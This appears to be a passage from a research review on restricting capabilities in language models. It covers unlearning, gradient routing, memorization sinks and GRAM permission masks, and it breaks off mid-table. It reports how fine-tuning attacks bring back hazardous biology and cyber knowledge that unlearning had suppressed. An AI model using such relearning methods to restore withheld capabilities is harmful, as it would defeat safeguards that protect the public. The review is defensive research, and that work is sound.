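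*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) describes how disabling one attention layer of a language model led another layer to compensate. Researchers call this self-repair. It is a problem for access control because the compensating layer may belong to the core, which stays active under all permission settings.

Redundancy also makes it hard to test components one at a time. If two components do the same job, removing either has little effect, but removing both destroys the function. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that two components can also push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, so that removing one changes a lot while removing both changes nothing. A language model has many thousands of components, so an operator can test only a tiny sample of the possible combinations.

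### Finding a fact and changing it

For several years, researchers who wanted to change a fact in a model assumed that they should find where it was stored and edit that place. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this assumption on GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, using 652 facts that the model completed correctly.

They located each fact by causal tracing. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", a model might assign "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the tokens for "The Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then copies the MLP outputs from a few neighbouring layers of the clean run into the noisy one. If the probability rises to about 0.46, copying those outputs has recovered half of the lost probability, which suggests that those layers carry the fact. Repeating this for each group of layers shows where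 the fact is active.

Hase and colleagues next used ROME, an editing method that makes a small change to one MLP matrix, to replace the correct answer with a false one. They tried this at nine layers and compared the success of each edit with the tracing result for that layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked at almost every layer, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

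They also tried other editing methods, and tried erasing facts instead of replacing them, which is closer to what an access permission requires. In all these variations, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the differences. They suggest this is because information about a fact builds up over many layers, so a strong edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing shows where information passes through on the way to an answer, which can be a different place from where an edit would most influence that answer.

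Overriding a fact leaves the original in place, which is also a problem for an operator who wants to withhold it. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LACUNA* by building models in which they knew in advance where the facts were stored. They took the profiles of 1,200 fictitious people from an existing dataset, divided them into six groups and continued training models of one and seven billion parameters. Training on text about each group could update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while training on ordinary text could update everything.

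Boglioni and colleagues then applied three current unlearning methods to half of the groups and checked which weights changed. They scored each method by the chance that a weight holding the targeted information had changed more, or in a more telling way, than a weight that did not hold it. A score of 0.5 means that the method picked weights no better than chance. The best of the three, SimNPO, scored 0.515 when it removed email addresses from the smaller model. A version of unlearning restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915, as expected. Judged only by the models' answers, the two methods looked almost equally successful.

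The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the models on other people's details and asked again for the removed details. The model with the correct weights changed leaked the fewest email addresses. But SimNPO prevented leaks of phone numbers and driving licences equally well, so changing the correct weights was not always an advantage.

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, whose 2023 experiments show that a popular method for locating facts does not identify the best place to change an answer. Boglioni and colleagues show that the true location can matter for lasting removal if it is known. They knew it only because they had confined the information during training, and they acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) takes a middle position. It treats evidence about location as one input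 to the choice of which parameters to update, and that choice may need to change as unlearning proceeds.

### How fast removed knowledge returns

A model that no longer answers a question may have lost the answer or may only have stopped giving it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a strict criterion for telling these apart. For example, if unlearning has removed the fact that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, the final weights should give no clue as to whether the original model had learned 1948 or 1949. The weights and the answer should have zero mutual information, which is close to non-interference for a single fact.

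To approximate the criterion, Deeb and Roger divided a collection of unrelated facts into five parts and applied unlearning to all five. Then, as an attacker would, they fine-tuned the model on the 628 questions in four of the parts and tested it on the fifth. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the fifth part had to come from information still in the weights. For knowledge acquired in pretraining, the attack recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy against every unlearning method they tested, as long as the unlearning had left the model's other abilities largely intact.

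Fine-tuning on even less data, as few as ten unrelated examples, restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed, according to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026). RMU is a widely used method that pushes a model's internal activations towards a random direction whenever the model processes hazardous text. Pruning deletes the weights or neurons that seem to matter most for a concept, but Cloud and colleagues cite work by Lo and colleagues (2024) in which pruned models quickly relearned the deleted concept. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the exact set of weights behind a task may be very hard to identify after training.

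Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for the quick recovery. They ranked the directions in a model's activation space by how much the activations varied along each one. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and these carry structure that many different texts share. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant directions, and fine-tuning on related text often reversed more than 90% of the change. In their simplified mathematical model, the fraction recovered along a direction with variance σ² after T steps of attack is approximately

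1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where c is a constant. If cσ²T is 3 for a dominant direction, the attack recovers 95% of the change. For a direction with one-hundredth of the variance, it recovers 3%.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed a method, MCU, that leaves the dominant directions out when it calculates what to unlearn. They combined it with CIR, a 2025 technique that filters similar directions out of each weight update, and with a method called MLP Breaking, which disrupts the outputs of MLP layers. They tested the combinations on Llama-3.1-8B with Deeb and Roger's attack. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, where guessing earns about 25%, the results were:

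| Unlearning method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Biology after unlearning | Biology after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The last row is a large improvement on what Deeb and Roger found. The model kept nearly all its general knowledge and still scored close to guessing after the attack. On questions about cyberattacks, the same combination scored 31.6% after the attack, compared with 57.6% for the original model. Xiao and colleagues tested only a limited amount of fine-tuning and left other means of recovery, such as jailbreak prompts, to later work. Their formula implies that a longer attack would recover more, although they argue that the training signal along the minor directions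 mostly averages out.

Other recent methods have made less progress. *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.970 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retention for facts about invented authors, but its performance suffered after one pass of fine-tuning on the forgotten material. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that resists such relearning better than common alternatives but less well than a model retrained without the data. Both attacks are harsher than Deeb and Roger's in one respect, because they show the model the forgotten facts again, so some of the recovery may be new learning. Roland and colleagues found that an unlearning method applied after pretraining resisted fine-tuning less well than modules built in during pretraining.

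### Training for separate clusters

Training can also encourage a network to divide into parts, without specifying what each part should contain. *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, the 2021 study that grouped neurons by the strength of their links, also tested two ways of doing this. One added a term to the training loss that favoured clearly separated groups, and the other started training from weights that already formed groups. Both made small networks easier to divide, with little drop in accuracy.

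*Modular Training of Neural Networks Aids Interpretability* (Golechha et al., 2025) describes networks trained with a penalty on connections between clusters of neurons, to keep the clusters from interacting. The clusters learned different and smaller circuits, so fewer components took part in a given computation, and individual clusters specialised, for example in particular labels of a classification task. However, this penalty acts only on the connections between neurons, so it does not let the developer choose what each cluster learns. Two clusters could each learn half of medicine and half of law without interacting, and neither would be useful as a medical module.

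### Splitting weights by function

The strongest argument for dividing a finished model is that researchers have been looking at the wrong units. Neurons, heads and experts are parts of the architecture, and a network's functions may cut across all of them. Parameter decomposition tries to find the functional parts directly. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) says that these parts should add up to the original weights, that as few as possible should help process any given input, and that each should be as simple as possible.

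Until recently, researchers had mostly applied these methods to toy networks. Bushnaq and colleagues extended them to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They approximated each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one direction, v, in its input and writes another direction, u, to its output. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method can separate functions in superposition. A second network estimates how much each piece matters for each token. During training, the method weakens the pieces estimated to be unimportant, partly at random and partly in whichever combination most disrupts the model's output, and penalizes any resulting change in that output. The search for disruptive combinations is meant to expose hidden dependencies between pieces.

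The result was about 10,000 active pieces, of which an average token needed 205. Many had recognisable functions. For example, two pieces helped the model close angle brackets. In one example, removing both lowered the probability of a closing ">" from 0.547 to 0.046 and made other closing marks, such as ")", more likely. Pieces in the attention layers typically spanned several heads, which supports the view that heads are the wrong unit.

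Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They chose a piece that responded to the first character of an emoticon, such as ":", and changed its output direction so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but a LoRA adapter trained on 947 examples produced the same behavior with fewer side effects. They describe the task as cherry-picked, because the model happened to have a few pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

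The decomposition is only approximate. With every piece switched on, the loss was 2.72, against 2.71 for the original model. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces with an importance above 0.5 for each token, the loss rose to 3.02, which the original model had reached after 8% of its training. A longer search could also still find combinations of pieces that the method had classed as unimportant but that ruined the output when weakened.

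An operator would need to know whether some pieces of the model matter for restricted requests and never for permitted ones. The experiments so far concern brackets, pronouns and emoticons, and none involves withholding a whole subject and then trying to elicit it. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest decomposing a model only on a chosen subset of data, which would reduce the compute needed for such a test. A field like virology would probably involve many pieces, and the operator would have to keep those also used for chemistry or ordinary English.

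Suppose that a decomposition succeeds in the three-feature example, so that the next layer reads each feature with its own piece. Deleting the piece that reads feature one would stop the network from acting on that feature without changing how it reads the other two, which deleting a neuron could not do. But the earlier layer would still produce (1, 0) whenever the restricted feature is present, so a short round of fine-tuning could train a new piece to read it. The remaining pieces would also come from a model trained on all the data, so the divided model would still fail the test of non-interference.

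## Can training confine a capability to parameters that can later be removed?

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to let a developer choose before training which weights will hold a capability, such as knowledge of virology, so that the developer doesn't have to search for it in the finished model. The method uses labels to confine what the model learns from restricted data to the chosen weights. If this works, deleting those weights removes the capability.

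### One training step

In ordinary training, a backward pass follows each forward pass. It computes the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and the training code then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient routing adds a mask:

1. The training code reads the example's label and selects the mask for it, usually a one or a zero for each part of the network.
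2. The forward pass runs as usual, through the core and the module together.
3. In the backward pass, the mask blocks the gradients of any weights that this example may not change.
4. The training code updates the remaining weights.

In its simplest form, the update to a weight w from example i is

w ← w − η · μ(w, i) · ∂Lᵢ/∂w

where η is the learning rate, Lᵢ is the loss on the example and μ is the mask. If μ is always 1, this is ordinary training. Cloud and colleagues' definition is more general. It attaches a multiplier to every connection in the computation and applies it to the gradient on its way back, and the multiplier can be a fraction or even a negative number.

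Suppose a network has one core weight c and one module weight m, both starting at 0, and predicts y = (c + m)x. The input x is 1 for text about viruses and 0 for everything else, and the correct output for virus text is 2. With a loss of ½(y − 2)², the first virus example gives both weights a gradient of −2. At a learning rate of 0.1, the two kinds of training go as follows:

| | After one step | At the end of training | Output without the module |
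|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | c = 0.2, m = 0.2 | c = 1, m = 1 | 1 |
| Virus text routed to m | c = 0, m = 0.2 | c = 0, m = 2 | 0 |

Both complete networks output 2, the correct value. Deleting m removes everything the routed network learned about viruses, but only half of what the ordinary network learned about them. In a language model, the forward pass on routed virology text runs through both parts, so the model can still use the English stored in the core, but training on that text can't change the core.

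### Deleting the module

Cloud and colleagues used this idea in a three-stage procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. They add new neurons to some layers, train the model from scratch while routing restricted tokens to those neurons, and then delete them. Deleting the neurons damages the rest of the model, which has learned to work alongside them, so they finish with a few steps of training on ordinary text to repair it.

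Their most thorough test used a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of children's stories. The restricted stories were those that mentioned forests, trees or woodland, about a fifth of the total. They labelled only some of these and treated the rest as ordinary text, to imitate a developer whose labels are incomplete. For comparison, they also trained a new model without the labelled stories, a method called data filtering.

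With half of the forest stories labelled, routing followed by deletion raised the loss on forest stories by about 0.5, while filtering raised it by about 0.3. With a quarter labelled, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15. These readings come from *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an online essay that argues for routing. When every forest story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to relearning, and routing did no better than the unlearning method RMU after Cloud and colleagues corrected for the general damage to the model. That damage was considerable and grew with the amount of text they routed.

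They also tried to remove virology from a model of 0.7 billion parameters. They routed only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially did more harm to the abilities they wanted to keep. After a short period of training on web text to repair the damage, and some retraining on biology, the loss was still 0.18 higher on biology and 0.03 higher on web text than before the deletion.

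A reader of the online post by Cloud and colleagues pointed out that this comparison was unfair, because the repair used 32 different examples while the biology retraining used the same two examples ten times, which gave the model much less to relearn from. Cloud and colleagues repeated the test by retraining on the model's normal mix of text. Loss on web text returned almost to its original level, but loss on biology text stayed about 0.1 above its original level. Routing therefore made a difference, but a smaller one than they first reported.

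### Selective Gradient Masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) fixed several weaknesses in the original procedure by Cloud and colleagues, which blocked gradients at the outputs of neurons and only in some layers. Restricted text could still change the other layers, as well as the second matrix in each MLP, which comes after the blocked neurons. The blocks also cut off gradients flowing to earlier layers, which distorted how the permitted weights learned. The new version, Selective Gradient Masking, computes all the gradients normally and then, on restricted text, sets those of the core weights to zero in every layer.

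It also divides the training text into three groups:

| Training text | Parts that run | Parts that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted | Core and module | Module |
| Confidently labelled as ordinary | Core | Core |
| Everything else | Core and module | Core and module |

Training on the second group helps the core work without the module, so deleting the module causes less disruption. The third group contains uncertain documents and most ordinary text.

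Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. In each layer, the biology module consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. They compared it with two filtered models. The weak filter left out articles that Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table gives each model's compute ratio, where 1 means it did as well as an unfiltered model trained on everything. The last column gives the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker needed to bring biology back to the unfiltered model's level.

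| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General topics | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 0.04–0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 325 |
| Strict filter | 0.04–0.05 | 0.33 | 1.15 | 350 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 350 |

Fine-tuning undid RMU, applied to the unfiltered model, in only 50 steps. Deleting a routed module was therefore about as hard to reverse as never training on biology, and it took seven times as much fine-tuning to undo as unlearning did. A model that is worse at everything might also relearn more slowly, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general ability matched the routed model's. In this comparison, the routed model took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered one. Its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed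 some of the biology only superficially.

The filtered models score above 1 on general topics because Shilov and colleagues trained them for the same number of steps, with additional general text replacing the missing articles. Routing uses that compute to learn biology that the developer later deletes. They found the same pattern when they removed military topics instead of biology.

All these figures describe the model without its module. An authorised user would want the module on, but the model's compute ratio on biology was then only 0.15, because full masking had made it poor at biology for everyone. Shilov and colleagues got a better result by using 256 neurons per layer in the module and letting biology text also update the embeddings and the second MLP matrices. The biology ratio rose to 0.70 with the module on, but also to 0.12 with it off. They describe these findings as early,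 and better settings may exist.

Part of the difficulty may be that such a small module cannot hold enough information. When Boglioni and colleagues confined invented personal details to randomly chosen weights, neither of their two models could reliably memorise the details in 1% or 2% of the eligible weights, but both could in 5%.

The timing of routing also matters. In the Wikipedia models of Wybitul and colleagues, the routed steps always came last, and separation increased most when their share of training rose from 40% to 60%. Cloud and colleagues tried to apply Expand, Route, Ablate to finished models by fine-tuning, but could not get it to work. A developer therefore has to choose the restricted subjects early in pretraining.

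### Absorption

Developers cannot label every restricted sentence in trillions of words of training data. Gradient routing may still work with incomplete labels because of an effect called absorption. Once labelled examples have specialised a module, the network tends to learn unlabelled restricted data mostly in that module.

Suppose that half of the virus texts for the two-weight network have no label. Labelled texts change only m, and unlabelled texts change both weights, so m grows twice as fast as c. Training ends with m at 1.33 and c at 0.67, so the network outputs 0.67 after the module is removed. Filtering out the labelled texts and training on the rest without a module would raise c to 2. The core learns less when the module is active because the module already supplies part of the answer on unlabelled texts, which leaves less error for the core to correct.

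If this explanation is right, absorption should fail when the module is off for unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues saw this failure with DEMix, an older design that gives each domain its own MLP. Unlabelled forest stories went through the MLP for ordinary stories, so that MLP learned about forests. When some forest stories were unlabelled, deleting the forest MLP slightly improved the model's performance on forest stories, because the ordinary MLP had trained on far more text.

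Absorption can also extend to related ideas. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model in which the word "California" could update the network only through a single number in the residual stream. The output words most closely aligned with that number came to include Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although none had been routed. In the virology experiment, nearly all of the loss increase remained when Cloud and colleagues left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation.

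To measure how much of a restricted capability a model learns outside the removable module, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the restricted capability. They left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the module, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. By the same measure, a data filter leaks 100% of whatever it misses. Leakage also fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but current frontier models are thousands of times larger, and Spanish is unusually easy to tell apart from English.

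To look for absorption directly, Shilov and colleagues took a model trained with perfect labels, turned off all the masks and measured how strongly each new example would change each part. Spanish text had a much larger effect on the Spanish module than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. But the two languages had effects of similar size on the core, with English's only slightly larger. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these changes, which they did not measure, matters as well as their size. Wybitul and colleagues found a weaker sign of absorption in their Wikipedia models. As routing increased, results for medicine, chemistry and earth science moved slightly away from those for other subjects, although all three were labelled as ordinary text. They suspect that the module was absorbing unlabelled biology from those articles.

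Absorption conflicts with non-interference, even when the labels are perfect. The core learns from unlabelled text while the module is running, so its corrections depend on what the module contains. If Rivera's salary changes in the payroll records, the payroll module changes, and the core's weights then end up very slightly different after it trains on the canteen menu. A developer could prevent this by switching off the module for all ordinary text, but then the module couldn't absorb anything. Developers should probably give up absorption if they are protecting secrets with reliable labels, but they need it to contain a dangerous capability that is hard to label.

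### Would a filter do just as well?

Routing needs labels that identify the restricted documents. Sceptics argue that labels good enough for routing are also good enough for filtering those documents out of the training data, which is simpler and doesn't slow down learning on everything else.

Filtering training data has a strong record. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* reports that filtering documents brought a model's score on questions about hazardous biology close to guessing, with no notable loss of unrelated knowledge. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered single tokens instead. To remove medicine but keep biology, they trained a small classifier to mark medical words and phrases in context. They then either excluded the marked tokens from the training loss or replaced them with a blank. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model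 needed one seven-thousandth of the compute to match the medical-text loss of the model trained with blanks, and about one-thirtieth to match that of a model trained on filtered documents. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The model trained with blanks also took 13 times as many tokens of medical fine-tuning to recover as a model treated with RMU.

Rathi and Radford also argue that filtering does not need excellent labels. A developer with a weak classifier can lower its threshold to catch more medical text. This also discards more harmless text, but more pretraining can make up for the loss. They found that token classifiers trained on crude labels could become more accurate than those labels, but document classifiers could not. Filtering of this kind is an alternative to absorption, since both methods extend a few labels to unlabelled text. But the filter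 does so before the model is trained, when a developer can still inspect the result.

Shilov and colleagues tested the sceptics' claim in the Spanish experiment by giving filtering and routing the same faulty labels. They varied how much Spanish the labels caught and how much English the labels wrongly flagged. When the labels caught all of the Spanish, filtering removed it at least as well as routing and usually left the model better at English. When the labels missed some, routing removed more Spanish, by the widest margin when the labels caught between 40% and 80% of it. With only 1% missed, routing removed Spanish nearly as well as a perfect filter, but the routed model's English was only as good as the filtered model's had been four-fifths of the way through training.

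Labels good enough for routing are thus not always good enough for filtering. However, Shilov and colleagues compared routing only with filters that remove whole documents, and a token filter with a low threshold would be a stronger baseline. When a filter removes whole articles, lowering its threshold can hurt performance on related subjects. Their strict Wikipedia filter reduced the compute ratio on related sciences to 0.33. They also point out that the hazardous-biology classifier behind *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of its targets, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

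The two sides also have different expectations about how well filtering will work on larger models. Shilov and colleagues cite research in which the number of poisoned documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew, which would mean that larger models need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford, however, found that their filters worked better on larger models. Poisoned documents are written to change a model's behaviour, so they may be a poor guide to the effect of medical sentences that a filter misses by accident.

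A commenter on *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* raised a different concern, that gradients passing back through the module would teach the restricted material to earlier layers. The commenter estimated a 63% chance, approximately, that the network's core would still learn the unwanted behaviour significantly better than under filtering. Masking the core's gradients prevents this for labelled text, and the low leakage in the Spanish experiment suggests that it is a minor problem for unlabelled text in small models.

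Filtering the training data is the better choice if the capability should be absent from every copy of the model and the labels catch nearly all of the relevant data. With access control, some users are supposed to have the capability. Filtering requires a second model to serve them, whereas a routed model only needs its module switched on. The weak point of routing is the module, which must work well enough that authorised users wouldn't prefer an ordinary model.

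### Removing one article out of six million

Selective Gradient Masking gives a broad subject its own weights. A company that might have to withdraw any one of a million documents could not give each document its own weights, because the model would be enormous. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses this by letting documents share neurons in different combinations.

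The MLP neurons in each layer consist of a backbone of 500, which every document uses, and a pool of 8,000 "sinks". Each Wikipedia article uses 100 sinks, chosen by a random number generator seeded with the article's title. Two articles share only one or two sinks on average, but about 75,000 of the six million articles use each sink. When the model trains on an article, the training code sets the other 7,900 sinks to zero. Training is otherwise normal.

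Nothing blocks the gradients to the backbone, so training on an article can change it. Facts end up in the sinks because of interference, a mechanism that Ghosal and colleagues take from their earlier *Memorization Sinks* (2025). Suppose that only one article gives the year in which a certain bridge opened. The article's sinks and the backbone both start to learn the year, but training on every other article also changes the backbone and tends to overwrite the year there. Only one article in 80 uses any given sink, so the sinks learn the year first. The error then disappears, the backbone gets no further training signal for the year, and any trace of it there fades. If a fact appears in many articles, they reinforce it in the backbone, and it stays there.

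Ghosal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model in this way and tested it with fill-in-the-blank questions. They scored each answer by dividing the probability of the correct answer by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, so a score above 1 means that the correct answer was more probable than the average wrong one. To withdraw an article, they used the sinks of the most similar other article in place of its own. Scores for facts found only in the withdrawn article mostly fell towards zero, while scores for facts shared with other articles hardly changed. The model could still predict a few of the unique facts, but so could a model retrained without the article, presumably by inferring them from related material. Two common unlearning methods lowered the scores for unique and shared facts at about the same rate.

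In a second experiment, the seven Harry Potter books were one source among 5,000 clusters of web text. With the books' sinks turned off, the model relearned the text no faster than a model that had never trained on it. By contrast, fine-tuning undid the effect of a standard unlearning method within ten steps. A model with this design averaged 56.0% on four standard tests of general ability, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model of the same size.

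This suits a company that wants to withhold individual records, such as Rivera's salary, better than one that wants to withhold virology. If every article is its own source, the central facts of virology appear in thousands of sources and therefore end up in the backbone, where permissions cannot restrict access to them. A developer could instead define all of virology as one source before training, as Ghosal and colleagues did with Harry Potter. Ghosal and colleagues have not shown how to handle a request that doesn't match the original division into sources, or that the separation survives later fine-tuning.

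The method also depends on the operator keeping the weights private. Anyone who has the file and the mask generator can switch an article back on by entering its title. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a developer can remove an article permanently by setting its sinks to zero, but other articles share those sinks. Each deletion zeroes 100 of the 8,000 sinks, so about 55 deletions would zero half of them. A developer could remove a handful of articles this way before releasing the weights, but not thousands.

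Ghosal and colleagues object to gradient routing because it prevents the core from learning anything from labelled documents, even ordinary English. That matters less when there are few restricted subjects and plenty of other text. Roland and colleagues accept this loss in GRAM, their method for routing several labelled subjects to separate modules in one model.

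## Can one pretrained model serve many different permission profiles?

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025), which appeared a year before GRAM, describes how an operator could tie access to removable modules to a user's identity. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system could both ask, in the same words, which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Users can also make up a legitimate reason for asking. Wybitul therefore proposes that the operator rely on credentials that a third party has checked outside the conversation, such as an affiliation with a research institute. Most requests would need no credentials, but those involving advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis or advanced cybersecurity would.

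To detect these subjects, Wybitul proposes a small expert module for each one, with a learned gate that switches it on. Gradient routing would train the virology module on virology text alone, and an extra term in the training loss would train the gate to open on such text. If the gate opened during an answer to someone without the right credentials, the server would stop the answer. A separate classifier can miss content that a more capable model understands, but here the model would have to open the gate to use the knowledge. The scheme works only if the core can't answer without the module, and Wybitul ran no experiments to test this.

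Roland and colleagues tested the modules but not the gate. In GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), the operator can choose the modules based on the user's credentials before the request runs, so the model doesn't have to recognise the request's subject.

### Sixteen profiles from four modules

GRAM changes only the MLP layers of a transformer. Each one contains a core MLP and a much smaller MLP for every restricted domain. The layer computes

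h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in), for i from 1 to N,

where h_in is the vector entering the layer, E₁ is the core MLP and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each mᵢ is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on, so m₁ = 1. The attention layers, the embeddings and the final output layer also belong to the core.

The main model has modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stands in for a company's private code. A user cleared only for virology gets the mask (1, 1, 0, 0, 0), so every MLP layer returns E₁(h_in) + E₂(h_in). The other three modules don't run, and deleting them would not change this user's output.

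| User's clearance | Core | Virology | Cybersecurity | Nuclear physics | Lisp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Virology | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Virology and cybersecurity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the four modules can be on or off, so one set of weights can serve 2⁴ = 16 profiles. If a user's clearance changes, the operator changes the mask without retraining the model. In the 800-million-parameter version, the core MLP has 6,400 neurons in each of 24 layers. Each module has 640 neurons per layer, or 49 million parameters across all layers.

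An operator can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1. As Roland and colleagues raised this number, the model's predictions in the module's domain improved steadily and its predictions on ordinary text stayed the same.

### What each batch of text can change

On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module both run. The module always learns from the batch, and the core learns from it with probability p_as, which Roland and colleagues call the auxiliary spread. On a batch of core text, the core runs and learns. With probability p_cr, the core robustness, the training code also switches on a randomly chosen module, which learns from the core text too. This prepares the core to work both with and without a module. The auxiliary factor, p_af, controls how often restricted text appears. A value of 3 triples its normal frequency, and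 the developer uses less core text to keep the total computation the same.

The 800-million-parameter model has a p_as of 0.5 and a p_cr of 0.2. Every virology batch changes the virology module, and about half also change the core. Out of 100 core batches, about 20 also run a module, and about five of those run the virology module. Anthropic's summary for general readers describes a simpler rule, in which the general-purpose weights stay frozen whenever the model trains on virology. That rule would mean a p_as of zero, which Roland and colleagues did not use in their main experiments.

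Each part of the model also had its own optimizer, the code that turns gradients into weight changes. The optimizer, AdamW, relies partly on averages of earlier gradients, so if all the parts shared one, it could keep changing the core during a batch that is supposed to leave it alone.

### How the compute ratio works

With its virology module off, a model predicts virology text less accurately, but the raw loss gives little idea of how much capability is missing. Late in training, even a small reduction in loss takes a great deal of computation. Roland and colleagues therefore compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary transformer trained on all the data. They measure the baseline's loss on each domain about 100 times during training and fit the curve

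L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants for that domain. Reading the curve backwards converts any loss into a number of steps. The compute ratio is the number of steps at which the baseline reaches the tested model's loss, divided by the number at which it reaches its own final loss.

Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps and ends with a loss of 2.50 on virology text. If s₀ is 0 and α is 0.1, the fitted curve gives a loss of 2.68 at 10,000 steps. A model that has that loss with its virology module off has a compute ratio of 0.5, and one with a loss of 2.87 has a ratio of 0.25. The fitted curve has no lower limit, so a model that predicts better than the baseline gets a ratio above 1.

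The ideal score is at least 1 on every domain a user may access and 0 on every other domain. But even a filtered model scores above 0 on withheld domains, because domains share some skills, so its score is a more realistic target there. If a model scores well below the filtered model on a withheld domain, it is usually worse at language in general, since the filtered model never trained on that domain.

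### The price of isolation

The first experiments used models of 26 million parameters and Simple Stories, a set of two million machine-written children's stories labelled with 48 topics. Roland and colleagues restricted the first four topics alphabetically: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. They varied p_as while keeping p_cr at 0.5. The last column gives the result after they fine-tuned the model on a small sample of the withheld stories.

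| p_as | Core topics | Permitted topics | Withheld topics | Withheld topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

All four numbers rise together. When restricted stories can always update the core, authorised users get a better model, but switching off a module removes little, and fine-tuning restores nearly all of what was removed. Roland and colleagues recommend values between 0.3 and 0.5.

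The other setting, p_cr, mainly affects ordinary text. In a second set of runs, with p_as at 0.3, a model with a p_cr of 0 scored 0.98 on core topics with every module off. Its score fell to 0.87 with one module on, because its modules had never run on ordinary stories during training. With p_cr between 0.4 and 0.8, the model scored about 0.93 with or without a module on. At 1, the core had never trained on ordinary stories without a module, and its score with every module off fell to 0.79.

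These settings also determine whether GRAM can meet the standard of non-interference. GRAM fails whenever p_as is above zero, because restricted text then changes the core directly. It also fails if p_as is zero but p_cr is above zero, because the core still learns while a restricted module is running, the same problem as with absorption. A company protecting payroll records would need to set both to zero. Its authorised users would then probably get worse results on ordinary text whenever a module was on, as in the run that scored 0.87.

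### Filtering, branches and unlearning

Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with several other ways of producing the same profiles, including branching and MaxEnt. Branching means training a base model on core text and then extending it separately for each restricted domain. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to spread its predictions evenly across all tokens when it processes withheld text.

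The figures below show the resources needed for five profiles in the 800-million-parameter experiment, one with core access only and one for each restricted domain. They are multiples of what one ordinary model needs.

| Method | How it produces a profile | Training compute | Parameters to store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Trains a new model on the permitted text | 5 | 5 |
| Full branches | Copies the base and fine-tunes every weight | 1 | 5 |
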